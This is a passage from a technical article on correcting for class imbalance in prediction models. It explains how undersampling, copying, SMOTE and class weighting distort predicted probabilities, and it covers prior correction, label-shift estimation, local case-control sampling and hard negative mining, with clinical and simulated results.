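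Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured how this would affect patients by computing net benefit, which is the number of correctly treated patients minus the number of unnecessarily treated ones, with the latter weighted by the harm that the chosen threshold implies. At thresholds of 0.3 or more, the balanced models scored below zero, which is worse than treating nobody. A predicted risk of 30% from such a model corresponds to a real risk of about 9%, so doctors who had decided to operate only above 30% would operate on many women whose real risk was lower.

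In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested how balancing affects logistic regression and five more flexible algorithms, using simulated data with 50%, 20% or 2% positives. The five were support vector machines, random forests, XGBoost (which builds trees one after another, each correcting the last), and two methods with undersampling built in, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble. They trained each algorithm on the original data and on data balanced in four ways, over 18 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each.

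On average, no balanced model was better calibrated than the models trained without correction. RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble overestimated risk even when trained on the original data. With 20% positives, their calibration intercepts were about −1.3, close to the −1.4 predicted for full balancing.

Balancing affected ranking less uniformly. At 2% positives, every form of balancing raised the ROC-AUC of support vector machines and random forests but lowered that of XGBoost. The two methods designed for imbalanced data ranked cases less well than plain logistic regression at all three ratios. So Elkan's expectation doesn't hold for every learner, although the simulations drew all cases from simple bell-shaped distributions with 8 or 16 features, and Carriero and colleagues tuned the support vector machines and XGBoost less thoroughly than the random forests.

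They repeated the comparison on 34,098 intensive-care patients, predicting death within 90 days. They trained on only 976 patients, the minimum under their sample-size calculation, and tested on the rest. All the balanced models overestimated the risk. Balancing slightly improved how well the support vector machine ranked patients by risk, but made every other algorithm rank them less well. The random forest trained on the original data ranked patients best.

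The largest of these comparisons, *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), uses only real data, from ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. In several cases, the people who had built a published model retrained it at the researchers' request, changing only the class ratio. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. The median change in ROC-AUC was −0.002 for copying, −0.004 for undersampling (which could be chance) and −0.01 for SMOTE. Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. That is a large increase for rare outcomes, since predicting a base rate of 4% for everyone gives a Brier score of only 0.038.

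Undersampling did improve one model's ranking, as measured by ROC-AUC. The ROC-AUC of a random forest that predicted low blood sugar, using 3.7 million intensive-care measurements, rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but its PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues suggest that with so many negatives, discarding most of them may have helped by changing how the trees split.

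To check the constant on real models, the table below compares the shift that Bayes' rule predicts with the calibration intercepts they measured.

| Outcome and model | Share of positives | Predicted shift | Original data | Undersampling | Copying | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
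| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Survival of sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | +2.53 | −0.46 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |

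In the sepsis dataset, the model predicts survival, which is the more common outcome. Balancing therefore made it underestimate the probability of survival, by almost exactly the expected amount.

Undersampling produces the predicted shift in every row of the table, whatever the model, but not in every model in the study. For a model of weekly low blood sugar, for instance, the intercept after undersampling was about −1.0, while the stated class ratio predicts −2.2. Copying and SMOTE also produce the predicted shift in logistic regression, but the shift can be much smaller in the two boosted-tree models of rare outcomes.

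Intharah and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Yang and colleagues built 1,566 models on four health databases and tested them on outside data. Random oversampling and undersampling generally did not raise the ROC-AUC, and they again led to overestimated risks.

Class weighting should have the same effect as copying, because counting each positive 99 times in the loss is much like including it 99 times in the training data. *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction* (2026) reports a random forest for sepsis patients, trained with and without class weights. On patients from another database, its ROC-AUC was 0.819 with weights and 0.820 without, but its Brier score was 0.162 with weights and 0.148 without. The best threshold was 0.384 with weights and 0.295 without, and once the researchers adjusted the threshold, the two versions had nearly the same balanced accuracy.

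Such weights can be extreme. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 review, describes a published suicide model that gave deaths 124 times the weight of other outcomes. If the weights had their full effect, a predicted risk of 50% from that model would correspond to an actual risk of about 0.8%.

*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* found that balancing significantly increased ROC-AUC, precision and recall for most algorithms in a clinical case study, in contrast to the reports that it leaves the ranking unchanged. It also led to overestimated risks. This is a single case study, whereas the evidence for an unchanged ranking comes from ten datasets and two sets of simulations. Precision before and after balancing is also comparable only if the test data have the same class ratio. Still, this study and the results for support vector machines and forests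 above are reasons not to rule out gains for a particular model and dataset.

### When prior correction is enough

The correction is exact if the model has learned the true probabilities for the balanced population. This requires that resampling did not change the distribution of examples within each class and that the model fitted the resampled data well.

Random undersampling meets the first condition. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) proves that it preserves the likelihood ratio in expectation but increases variance when few negatives remain. Random copying also leaves the distribution within each class unchanged on average. For logistic regression, changing the model's constant term corrects the probabilities.

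Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived the relation between balanced and natural probabilities for random undersampling and oversampling. Their plug-in estimator replaces the unknown true balanced probability in that relation with the prediction of a model trained on balanced data. In simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial, with logistic regression and tree-based models, the uncorrected predictions were very poorly calibrated. The plug-in estimator generally improved calibration and achieved the same ROC-AUC. Since balancing generally didn't improve the ROC-AUC, they consider it hard to justify for anyone who wants calibrated predictions, even with a correction available.

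SMOTE fails the first condition because it places synthetic positives on lines between real ones, where real positives may be more or less common. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested prior correction on boosted trees trained with SMOTE on five public datasets. The paper measured expected calibration error, which is the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency, averaged over ten bins of predictions weighted by their number of cases. Prior correction left the error essentially unchanged, moving it from 0.090 to 0.096, but on a dataset of adults' incomes it raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082.

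Liu hypothesizes that this happens because the class is altered. In the table above, SMOTE shifted the predictions for death within 48 hours by only a fraction of the expected constant, perhaps because the boosted trees could distinguish synthetic patients from real ones. Subtracting the full constant from such a model's predictions would make the odds about 14 times too low, which could be how the harm arises. The same model trained on copied positives would also be overcorrected, about eightfold, even though copying doesn't alter the class.

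That last case points to the second condition. An overfitted model gives scores too close to 0 or 1, and a strongly regularised one, whose training penalises complex rules, gives scores too close to 0.5. These errors stretch or shrink the log-odds, and prior correction can't undo them because it only adds a constant. The case in the earlier example should get a score of 0.95 on balanced data and a probability of 0.16 in the field. If an overfitted model doubles its log-odds, the score is 0.997, which prior correction turns into 0.78. If an over-regularised model halves them, the score is 0.81 and the corrected probability is only 0.04.

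The calibration slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 for one whose predictions are too extreme. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, copying positives pushed the slope below 1. Re-estimating the model's constant term on the original training data brought the calibration intercepts back to about zero, so the average predicted risk was right again. Carriero and colleagues did the same with their validation data, and the slopes did not change. After this recalibration, models trained on balanced data were seldom better calibrated than those trained on unbalanced data. The exceptions, in some scenarios, were random forests and support vector machines trained on undersampled data, and random forests trained on copied positives.

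*Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) concludes that the formula is unsuitable for random forests trained on undersampled data.

A developer who has held out labelled data with the natural class ratio can fit the conversion to that data instead of calculating it. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function that maps scores to observed frequencies. In Liu's experiment, it cut the calibration error of the SMOTE models from 0.090 to 0.026. ROC-AUC also fell, from 0.863 to 0.835, partly because the held-out cases were no longer available for training.

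Platt scaling, another popular method, fits a logistic regression to the model's scores. Phelps and colleagues proved that its usual form can't correctly convert the scores of a model that has learned the undersampled data perfectly, because it assumes that the true log-odds rise in a straight line with the score. In the 1% example, the log-odds rise by 2.9 as the score goes from 0.5 to 0.95, and by another 1.7 as it goes from 0.95 to 0.99, a stretch less than a tenth as long. Fitting the regression to the log-odds of the score instead solves this problem. The usual form does work for models that push their scores towards 0.5 in a particular S-shaped way. For models with other errors, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the log-odds of the score.

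### When the base rate is unknown

Prior correction requires the base rate in deployment, and errors in that rate carry over almost directly into the corrected probabilities. A score of 0.95 from a model trained on balanced data corresponds to a probability of 0.16 at a base rate of 1% and 0.28 at 2%. Elkan considers it reasonable to train at a 50% base rate when the real one is still unknown, since the probabilities can be converted later. But someone still has to estimate the real rate, often without labels from deployment.

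Suppose a classifier trained on balanced data is calibrated for such data and gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1. It must then give the higher score to 90% of positives and 10% of negatives. In deployment, 180 of 1,000 unlabelled cases get the higher score. How many are positive?

One method uses the confusion matrix. The share of cases flagged is TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π), and solving for π gives

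$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.18-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 10\%$$

The other method, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002, uses the scores themselves. It starts with the training base rate, corrects every score to the current estimate of the field's base rate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate, and repeats. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the update, which for two classes and *N* cases with scores *s*ₖ is

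$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}}\,s_k}{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}}\,s_k+\frac{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}\,(1-s_k)}$$

In the example, the first estimate of the base rate is the average of the original scores, 24.4%. Adjusting to that base rate changes the score of 0.9 to 0.74 and the score of 0.1 to 0.035, and the adjusted scores average 16.2% over the 1,000 cases. The next rounds give 13.2%, 11.7% and 11.0%, and the estimate settles at 10%, where the original score of 0.9 becomes 0.5. This base rate makes the observed scores most likely. The method needs no model of the features, so it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, including image classifiers.

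According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), the iterative method beat both the confusion-matrix method and no adaptation in experiments by Saerens and colleagues. But *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) explains that the iterative method treats the classifier's probabilities as true. If the classifier in the example overconfidently gave scores of 0.99 and 0.01 to the same cases, the estimate would settle at 17.3%. The confusion-matrix method would still give 10%, because it uses measured error rates. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier also has to be reasonably accurate, a condition that the original paper states but later work rarely mentions.

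A later variant therefore calibrates the classifier first. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method for neural networks, divides all the logits by one number. It can leave the average prediction for a class wrong even on data like those used for fitting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* reports that, with a version of calibration that removes this bias, the iterative method did better in experiments than two methods that estimate the new class shares and retrain the classifier with weights.

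Calibrating on old data does not help if the cases within the classes have changed. Suppose the base rate in the example stays at 10% but a new kind of negative raises the false positive rate from 10% to 15%. The classifier now flags 22.5% of cases, and both methods estimate a base rate of 15.6%. This error can't be detected from the unlabelled data, because a real rise in positives would look the same. Prior correction would then raise every probability when it should have left them unchanged. Distinguishing the two explanations would require labels for some recent cases.

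Very low base rates are a problem for the same reason. If 0.1% of cases are positive and the false positive rate is 10%, but the developers measured it as 9.5%, the confusion matrix method estimates a base rate of about 0.7%, seven times the true value. The methods are more useful when positives are at least about as common as the classifier's false positives.

If the base rate drifts, the estimate needs to be repeated on recent cases. With 1,000 cases, the estimate in the example could fall anywhere from about 7% to 13% by chance alone. Using more cases narrows that range, but the older ones may date from before the change.

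### When only the order matters

Some uses don't need probabilities. If a fraud team can investigate 100 payments a day and takes the 100 with the highest scores, multiplying all the odds by 99 doesn't change which payments it investigates, so it needs neither the base rate nor a correction. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* makes a similar point about medicine, where a poorly calibrated model may still be useful if doctors mainly need to separate low-risk from high-risk patients. This is a fair reply to the clinical studies, which judge models largely by their calibration. However, balancing is useful for such tasks only if it improves the ranking.

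Separating patients into two groups still requires a threshold, which the team has to set on cases with the natural ratio or translate from the balanced scale. Miscalibration also matters when the scores are combined with other quantities. Suppose the fraud team ranks payments by expected loss, the probability of fraud times the amount. With balanced scores, a $400 payment scored 0.99 has an apparent expected loss of $396, and a $1,000 payment scored 0.5 has an apparent expected loss of $500, so the larger payment comes first. At a base rate of 1%, the correct expected losses are $200 and $10, so the smaller payment should come first.

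## Undersampling and the information it discards

Prior correction puts probabilities back on the right scale after undersampling, but it can't bring back the discarded negatives. The cost of losing them is easiest to calculate for a very simple task, estimating how far apart the two classes are on one feature, such as the average amount of fraudulent and legitimate payments. If the feature has the same variance σ² in both classes, the estimated difference between the means has a variance of

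$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)$$

where *n*₁ is the number of positives and *n*₀ the number of negatives. Here is what happens to a dataset of 1,000 positives and 99,000 negatives as developers discard negatives at random:

| Negatives kept | Share of all data discarded | Variance relative to the full data |
|---|---|---|
| 99,000 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 89% | 1.09 |
| 5,000 | 94% | 1.19 |
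| 2,000 | 97% | 1.49 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 1.98 |

Balancing discards 98% of the data but only doubles the variance, which makes the typical error about 40% larger. Discarding half the positives and keeping every negative would increase the variance by about as much. Keeping five negatives per positive raises the variance by only 19%.

### Why the positives set the limit

In the full data, the negatives contribute only 1% of the variance, because 99,000 cases already determine their mean almost exactly. Adding any number of negatives would therefore reduce the variance by at most 1%, while another 1,000 positives would nearly halve it.

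Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that when positives are very rare, the variance of logistic regression's coefficients is inversely proportional to the number of positives, not the size of the dataset. In one simulation, Wang increased the data from 1,000 to a million cases while the average number of positives rose only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the slope fell about ninefold, close to the eightfold increase in positives.

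Wang also proved that undersampling loses no information in the limit if the remaining negatives still far outnumber the positives, but does lose some if the two are about equal. In a simulation with roughly 400 positives among 100,000 cases, a balanced sample lost a significant amount of information. With more than about 10,000 negatives, or 25 per positive, the estimates were almost as good as with the full data.

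Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021) extended these results to other models, including neural networks, in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*. They assume that the model can represent the true relationship and that positives are rare whatever the features of a case. Car crashes fit the second assumption, because using a phone while driving makes a crash much more likely but still improbable. COVID-19 infections don't fit it, because they may be rare in the population but common among people who live with someone infected.

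### Rare negatives that look like positives

The variance calculation assumes negatives are interchangeable, which is often untrue for a detector. Suppose 200 of the 99,000 legitimate payments are expensive purchases abroad, and 20 of the 1,000 frauds look just like them. A payment of this kind then has a 9% chance of being fraudulent. Balancing keeps one negative in 99, so about two of the 200 legitimate purchases remain, alongside all 20 frauds.

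Prior correction allows for this on average, since odds of 20 to 2 divided by 99 give 9% again. But the number of such purchases in the sample varies by chance. If only one remains, the corrected probability is 17%, and if four remain it is 5%. There is a 13% chance that none remain, in which case a flexible model may learn that every such payment is fraudulent, and dividing its very high odds by 99 may not help much. According to *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, the variance of the estimated likelihood ratio is inversely proportional to the number of negatives kept. That number is about two for these payments, although the whole sample has 1,000 negatives.

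A simple model can partly compensate for the missing cases because it fits one rule to all the data. A decision tree or a neural network relies more on the cases near its decision boundary, and random undersampling removes negatives there at the same rate as everywhere else.

If the detector flags all payments of this kind, its false positive rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. That adds about two false alarms in total on a balanced test set with 1,000 negatives, but about two for every fraud at a base rate of 0.1%. At that base rate, precision can't exceed a third even if the detector makes no other mistakes.

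Balancing can also make the estimates of an overly simple model misleading, however much data there is. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, invent a rare disease for which eating oatmeal raises the risk of people with a family history but lowers everyone else's. Their logistic regression has one coefficient for oatmeal and one for family history, so it can't represent both effects. It estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when fitted to the full population, but by 0.44 when fitted to a balanced sample, which makes oatmeal look protective instead of harmful.

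Balancing makes the oatmeal coefficient wrong because logistic regression gives the most weight to cases whose probabilities are near 50%. In the full population, only people with a family history have risks high enough to influence the fit much. Balancing raises everyone's odds, so people without a family history start to influence it too. Prior correction doesn't fix the coefficient because it changes only the constant term.

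### Undersampling in tree ensembles

Liu compared undersampling with SMOTE on five public datasets, using random forests and gradient boosting. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over both models and ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation.

| Dataset | Negatives per positive | Positives | No resampling | SMOTE | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.9 | 268 | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.151 |
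| Credit risk | 2.3 | 300 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.181 |
| Speech sounds | 2.4 | 1,586 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| Incomes | 3.2 | 1,915 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.123 |
| Yeast genes | 70.1 | 34 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.395 |

On average, SMOTE raised the error from 0.052 to 0.061 and undersampling raised it to 0.186. The damage was by far the worst on the yeast data, which have only 34 positives in total. Each training set has about 27 of them, so undersampling to balance the classes shrinks it from about 1,900 cases to 54.

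Liu attributes the error of 0.395 to this sharp drop in sample size, because a random forest trained on an equally small balanced sample had almost the same error, 0.397. But the second sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sample size from that of the shifted class ratio.

The changed class ratio seems to explain much of the damage. Only 1.4% of the yeast genes are positive, so an error of 0.395 means that the models predicted an average probability of about 41%, if they overestimated throughout. Prior correction would reduce a prediction of 41% to about 1%. The small sample probably adds to the problem by leaving the models unable to recognise clear negatives, which should score far below 41% even after balanced training. The changed ratio is the likelier cause in the income data, where the error rises more than fivefold even though balancing still leaves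 about 3,060 training cases.

ROC-AUC is a better guide to lost information, because a uniform shift in the odds doesn't affect it. It averaged 0.850 without resampling, 0.839 with undersampling and 0.867 with SMOTE. These values support Liu's advice against aggressive undersampling when the imbalance is extreme, but much less dramatically than the calibration errors do.

### Combining several balanced subsets

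A developer can train several models on different balanced subsets and combine their predictions. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey of resampling methods, describes the best-known version, EasyEnsemble. This method draws several random subsets of negatives, each as large as the set of positives, and adds all the positives to each subset. It then trains a boosted classifier on each balanced set.

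In the opening example, averaging the estimates from five subsets that don't overlap gives the same variance as keeping five negatives per positive, a 19% increase instead of a doubling. According to *Data Balancing Strategies*, EasyEnsemble takes about as long to train as ordinary undersampling when both use the same total number of weak classifiers.

The ensemble doesn't fully solve the problem of rare negatives. Each model still trains on only about two of the 200 expensive purchases abroad, too few to learn how such purchases differ from fraud. Averaging the models' predictions reduces their chance errors but can't add a distinction that no model has learned. The combined probabilities still need correcting. The survey reports that EasyEnsemble had a higher ROC-AUC and F1 than many competing methods, whereas it ranked poorly in the simulations by Carriero and colleagues.

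Later ensembles choose their negatives less randomly. BalanceCascade trains its models in sequence and drops negatives that earlier models classify correctly. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Self-paced Ensemble for Highly Imbalanced Massive Data Classification*, argue that noise and overlap between the classes make classification difficult, as does the class ratio, so their method accounts for how hard each negative is to classify.

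### Local case-control sampling

Epidemiologists call positives cases and negatives controls, and they have long drawn equal numbers of each to save on expensive measurements. Fithian and Hastie point out that a control resembling the cases is often more useful than one that is obviously healthy. Their method, local case-control sampling, uses a rough first model, called the pilot, to find the useful examples:

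1. Use the pilot to estimate each example's probability of being positive, *p̃*.
2. Keep each negative with probability *p̃* and each positive with probability 1 − *p̃*.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the examples kept.
4. Add the pilot's coefficients, including its constant term, to the new ones.

Step 2 is more likely to keep examples with surprising labels. If the pilot gives expensive purchases abroad a 9% probability of fraud, the sample will include about 18 of the 200 legitimate ones and 18 of the 20 frauds. Balancing kept two of the legitimate ones. For payments with a 0.01% probability of fraud, the method keeps about one legitimate payment in 10,000.

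Step 4 works for the same reason as prior correction. The sampling multiplies an example's odds of being positive by (1 − *p̃*)/*p̃*, which subtracts the pilot's log-odds from the true log-odds. The new regression therefore estimates only the difference between the two, and adding the pilot's log-odds back gives the complete model.

If logistic regression is the right model and the pilot is accurate and comes from separate data, the coefficients have exactly twice the variance they would have with the full data, even if the sample is a tiny fraction of the whole. Multiplying every example's probability of being kept by a number *c* greater than 1 (and giving extra weight to examples whose probability would exceed 1) lowers the factor from 2 to 1 + 1/*c*. With *c* = 5, the variance is only 20% higher than with the full data, and the sample is about three times as large as with *c* = 1.

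The method helps most when the labels of most examples are easy to predict. In a simulation with 50 features and 10% positives, Fithian and Hastie kept about one example in 200. The total variance of the coefficients was 0.039, against 0.87 for ordinary balanced sampling. They also tested the method on 350,000 web pages, which were fairly balanced (about 60% spam) but mostly easy to classify. In repeated draws of 100,000 pages, the method's estimates had a little over twice the variance of estimates from the full data, while those from ordinary balanced sampling had about five times the variance. In both tests, they gave balanced sampling about twice as many examples to account for the ones their method used to train the pilot model.

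The pilot can be yesterday's model, or one trained on a balanced sample with weights that undo the balancing. It doesn't need to be very good, because the sampling partly corrects some of its mistakes. For example, if the pilot gives expensive purchases abroad too high a fraud probability *p̃*, nearly all the legitimate ones enter the sample, and the new regression can learn from them. But when the model is too simple, the final estimates approach the best available fit only if the pilot's estimates do too.

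Wang and colleagues developed a similar method for neural networks, which keeps all the positives and is more likely to keep negatives with a high predicted probability of being positive. They tested it on more than 300 billion records of advertisements shown by ByteDance, with about one click for every 80 records without a click. It achieved a higher ROC-AUC than random undersampling, especially at moderate sampling rates. It worked best when every negative had at least a minimum probability of being kept, so that the sample contained both easy and hard negatives.

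### Mining hard negatives

Programs that find objects in photographs have an extreme version of the same problem, because every region that doesn't contain the object is a negative example. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) puts the imbalance in modern datasets at between one million and ten million negatives for each positive, and traces the usual remedy, hard negative mining, back to 1994.

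*Learning detectors quickly using structured covariance matrices* (2014) describes a procedure for choosing which negatives to train on. Developers train a first detector on a random subset of negatives and run it on the full set. They add the strongest false positives to the training data, train a new detector, and repeat. This finds rare negatives that a random sample would miss, but each round requires searching all the data.

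*Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) applies hard negative mining to a network whose training already uses random undersampling. There can be 100 background regions for every region with a face, and undersampling reduces this to three in each training batch. Mining then adds the background regions that the trained network mistakes for faces.

Too much emphasis on hard negatives can make a detector miss positives. In *Detecting Mammals in UAV Images* (2018), a network that detects animals in drone photographs first trains normally for 80 passes through the data. The four background squares with the highest scores in each image then get extra weight, but only half as much as the animals, so that the network can still recognize animals.

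Wrong labels are another danger. Undetected fraud is labelled as legitimate, and a good detector will give it a high score, so mining will select it as a hard negative. *Geometric Manifold Rectification for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) warns that methods emphasising hard examples can be sensitive to such noise. Hard negative mining also changes the mix of negatives without a known selection probability for each one, so prior correction doesn't apply. In local case-control sampling, these probabilities are known, which makes an exact correction possible.

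### The case for undersampling

The simplest reason to undersample is to save storage and computing time. Wang and colleagues had to drop 80% of the negatives at random before their experiment because they couldn't store them all, and training on samples of the rest still took up to two days on 1,200 processor cores. Fithian and Hastie add that developers can use the time they save to try more models or retrain more often, which may improve the final result more than the extra negatives would have.

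Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, make a stronger argument. They study a classifier's excess risk, which is its error rate minus the lowest possible error rate. For each learning method, they consider the distribution of data on which it does worst, and they ask how good the best method can be by this standard. They proved that with *n*₁ positives, no method can guarantee an average excess risk below

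$$\frac{1}{600\,n_1^{1/3}}$$

no matter how many negatives it has. They also proved that a simple method achieves the same rate after undersampling. It divides the range of the feature into bins and predicts the more common class in each bin. Its excess risk is at most a constant divided by *n*₁^(1/3), so undersampling is "minimax optimal" up to a constant factor.

The explanation is much like that for the difference in means. Even someone who knew the distribution of negatives perfectly would need more positives to determine which class is more common at each point.

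Results on photographs are consistent with this. Chatterji and colleagues trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, starting with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images and weighting errors on dogs more heavily. Adding only dog images raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about six percentage points, while adding only cat images brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy.

The theorem establishes optimality only up to constant factors, and the doubling of variance in the opening example is one such factor. With 1,000 positives, the lower bound on excess risk is only 0.017 percentage points, so one method could still perform considerably better than another.

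The proof also assumes that nothing is known about the data except that the density of each class changes gradually along a single feature. Chatterji and colleagues say that extending it to more features is easy. The assumption of gradual change rules out small, dense clusters. For example, a separate cluster with 0.2% of the negatives would have to spread over at least 9% of the feature's range. Real data often have more structure, which a method could use to learn from the extra negatives, and Chatterji and colleagues leave that possibility open. They compared undersampling with the best published method on six benchmarks, some with rare classes and others with rare groups. Undersampling did better or came within about three percentage points on four, but was 6.4 points behind on a set of photographs in 100 classes and 9.1 points behind on a language task.

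For detectors of rare things, the most important assumption is that the test data are balanced. On balanced data, a type of negative that makes up 0.2% of the negative class can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, even if it causes most of the false alarms in deployment.

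## Copied and synthetic examples, and overfitting to the rare class

Oversampling keeps every negative, so the training set retains the legitimate purchases abroad that random undersampling loses. But neither copied nor synthetic positives increase the number of observed frauds.

Suppose a developer copies each of 1,000 positives until it appears 99 times, to match 99,000 negatives. The copies don't change the mean of the positives, so the variance of the estimated difference between the class means stays the same. Software that counts the copies as independent cases will underestimate that variance fiftyfold and report a standard error about seven times too small.

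*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* proves a more general version for classifiers tested on balanced data. Up to logarithmic factors, training on copied positives has as good a guarantee as training on a true balanced sample with twice as many cases as there are real positives. In this example, that sample would have 2,000 cases, while the resampled training set has 198,000. Undersampling has a similar guarantee. The paper suggests undersampling when computing time is scarce and copying when data are scarce.

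### Copying as class weighting

Copying every positive the same number of times has the same effect on the training loss as class weighting. Copying at random only approximates this, because some positives get more copies than others. In the example, about two-thirds of the positives would appear between 89 and 109 times.

In a regularised linear model, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, a single odd positive has limited influence even after copying. The model has one coefficient per feature, so a change that fits the odd positive also changes the scores of the other 999 positives, which are copied just as often. *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026) cites Owen's 2007 proof that, in logistic regression with a fixed set of positives, the coefficients depend on the positives only through their mean as the number of negatives approaches infinity. Copying every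 positive three times leaves that mean unchanged, so it can't change the coefficients in this limit. The larger step of copying until the classes are equal can change the coefficients if the model is too simple, as in the oatmeal example.

Copying can also weaken regularisation. If the software sums the loss instead of averaging it, the 98,000 extra cases reduce the effect of a fixed penalty, so the developer needs to retune the penalty.

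### How a tree isolates a copied positive

Decision trees can treat a small region separately from the rest of the data, so copying can do more damage. Suppose one region contains 20 legitimate payments and one fraud, and the true fraud rate for such payments is about 5%. The developer requires at least five cases in each leaf, the final groups into which the tree sorts the data, so the tree can't put the fraud in a leaf of its own. If it keeps the whole region in one leaf, it estimates a fraud probability of 1/21, or 4.8%, which is close to the true rate.

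After copying, the region contains 99 identical frauds and the same 20 legitimate payments. A few more splits put the frauds in their own leaf, which has 99 cases, far above the minimum of five, and an estimated fraud probability of 100%. Any future payment that falls into the same small box gets that probability.

Prior correction can't fix this, because a probability of 100% means infinite odds. Some programs smooth the estimate by adding one imaginary case of each class to every leaf. The leaf's odds are then 100 to 1, and dividing by 99 gives a probability of about 50%, which is still ten times too high.

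Copying also makes pruning less effective. C4.5 prunes using a pessimistic estimate of each leaf's error rate, which depends on how many cases the leaf contains, and copies count as separate cases. With default settings, the estimate is 75% for a leaf with one correctly labelled case but 1.4% for a leaf with 99, so C4.5 is much more likely to keep the second leaf.

Class weights favour the same split, but the tree can't make it if the software counts actual cases towards the minimum leaf size. Random forests have a further safeguard because each tree trains on a random draw from the data. An ordinary positive is missing from about 37% of the trees, which limits its influence on the average, but a positive with 99 copies is in the training data of practically every tree.

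Chawla and colleagues observed this kind of overfitting on the mammograms. Each training set had about 233 calcifications and 9,831 negatives, and they added up to five times as many positives, either by copying or with SMOTE. At the higher levels, copying produced much larger trees than SMOTE, and these trees recognised fewer calcifications. In one region that the original tree had labelled negative, the tree trained with copies drew small boxes around three calcifications.

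### The SMOTE procedure

To make one synthetic positive, SMOTE follows these steps:

1. Take a real positive, the seed. In this example its two features are (2, 4).
2. Find the seed's nearest neighbours among the other positives, usually five.
3. Pick one of them at random, here (6, 2).
4. Subtract the seed from the neighbour, which gives (4, −2).
5. Draw a random fraction between 0 and 1, here 0.25.
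6. Multiply the difference by the fraction and add the result to the seed. This gives (2, 4) + (1, −0.5) = (3, 3.5), which enters the training set as a positive.

The new point is a quarter of the way from the seed to the neighbour. The program repeats the steps until it has enough positives. In the notation of Intharah and colleagues, with seed **x**ᵢ, neighbour **x**ⱼ and fraction λ, the rule is

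$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x}_i + \lambda(\mathbf{x}_j-\mathbf{x}_i)$$

The original SMOTE paper is inconsistent about step 5. Its text describes a point on the line between the two positives, but its pseudocode draws a new fraction for each feature. With fractions of 0.25 and 0.75, the example would give (3, 2.5), which is off the line. *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* (Blagus and Lusa, 2013) used one fraction for all features to keep the point on the line.

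The choice of neighbours depends on units, because a feature measured in cents has a hundred times as much effect on distances as the same feature in euros. Developers therefore usually rescale the features first. Categories such as country or type of shop cannot be meaningfully interpolated, so they need a modified version of the method.

### Synthetic positives among the negatives

SMOTE selects neighbours only from the positives, without using the locations of the negatives. Suppose a dense group of negatives lies around (4, 3), halfway between the two positives in the example. Any fraction between 0.4 and 0.6 puts the new point within that group, so about one in five of the synthetic positives on this line would fall where nearly every real case is negative.

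SMOTE is especially likely to mix different kinds of positives when one kind has few examples. If the data contain only three frauds of a certain kind, only two of each one's five neighbours can be of the same kind, and the other three must be frauds of other kinds. On average, 60% of the synthetic frauds made from these three will lie between them and frauds of other kinds. If some thieves test a stolen card with a €1 payment and others spend €900 at once, SMOTE may generate frauds of €450, whether or not such frauds exist.

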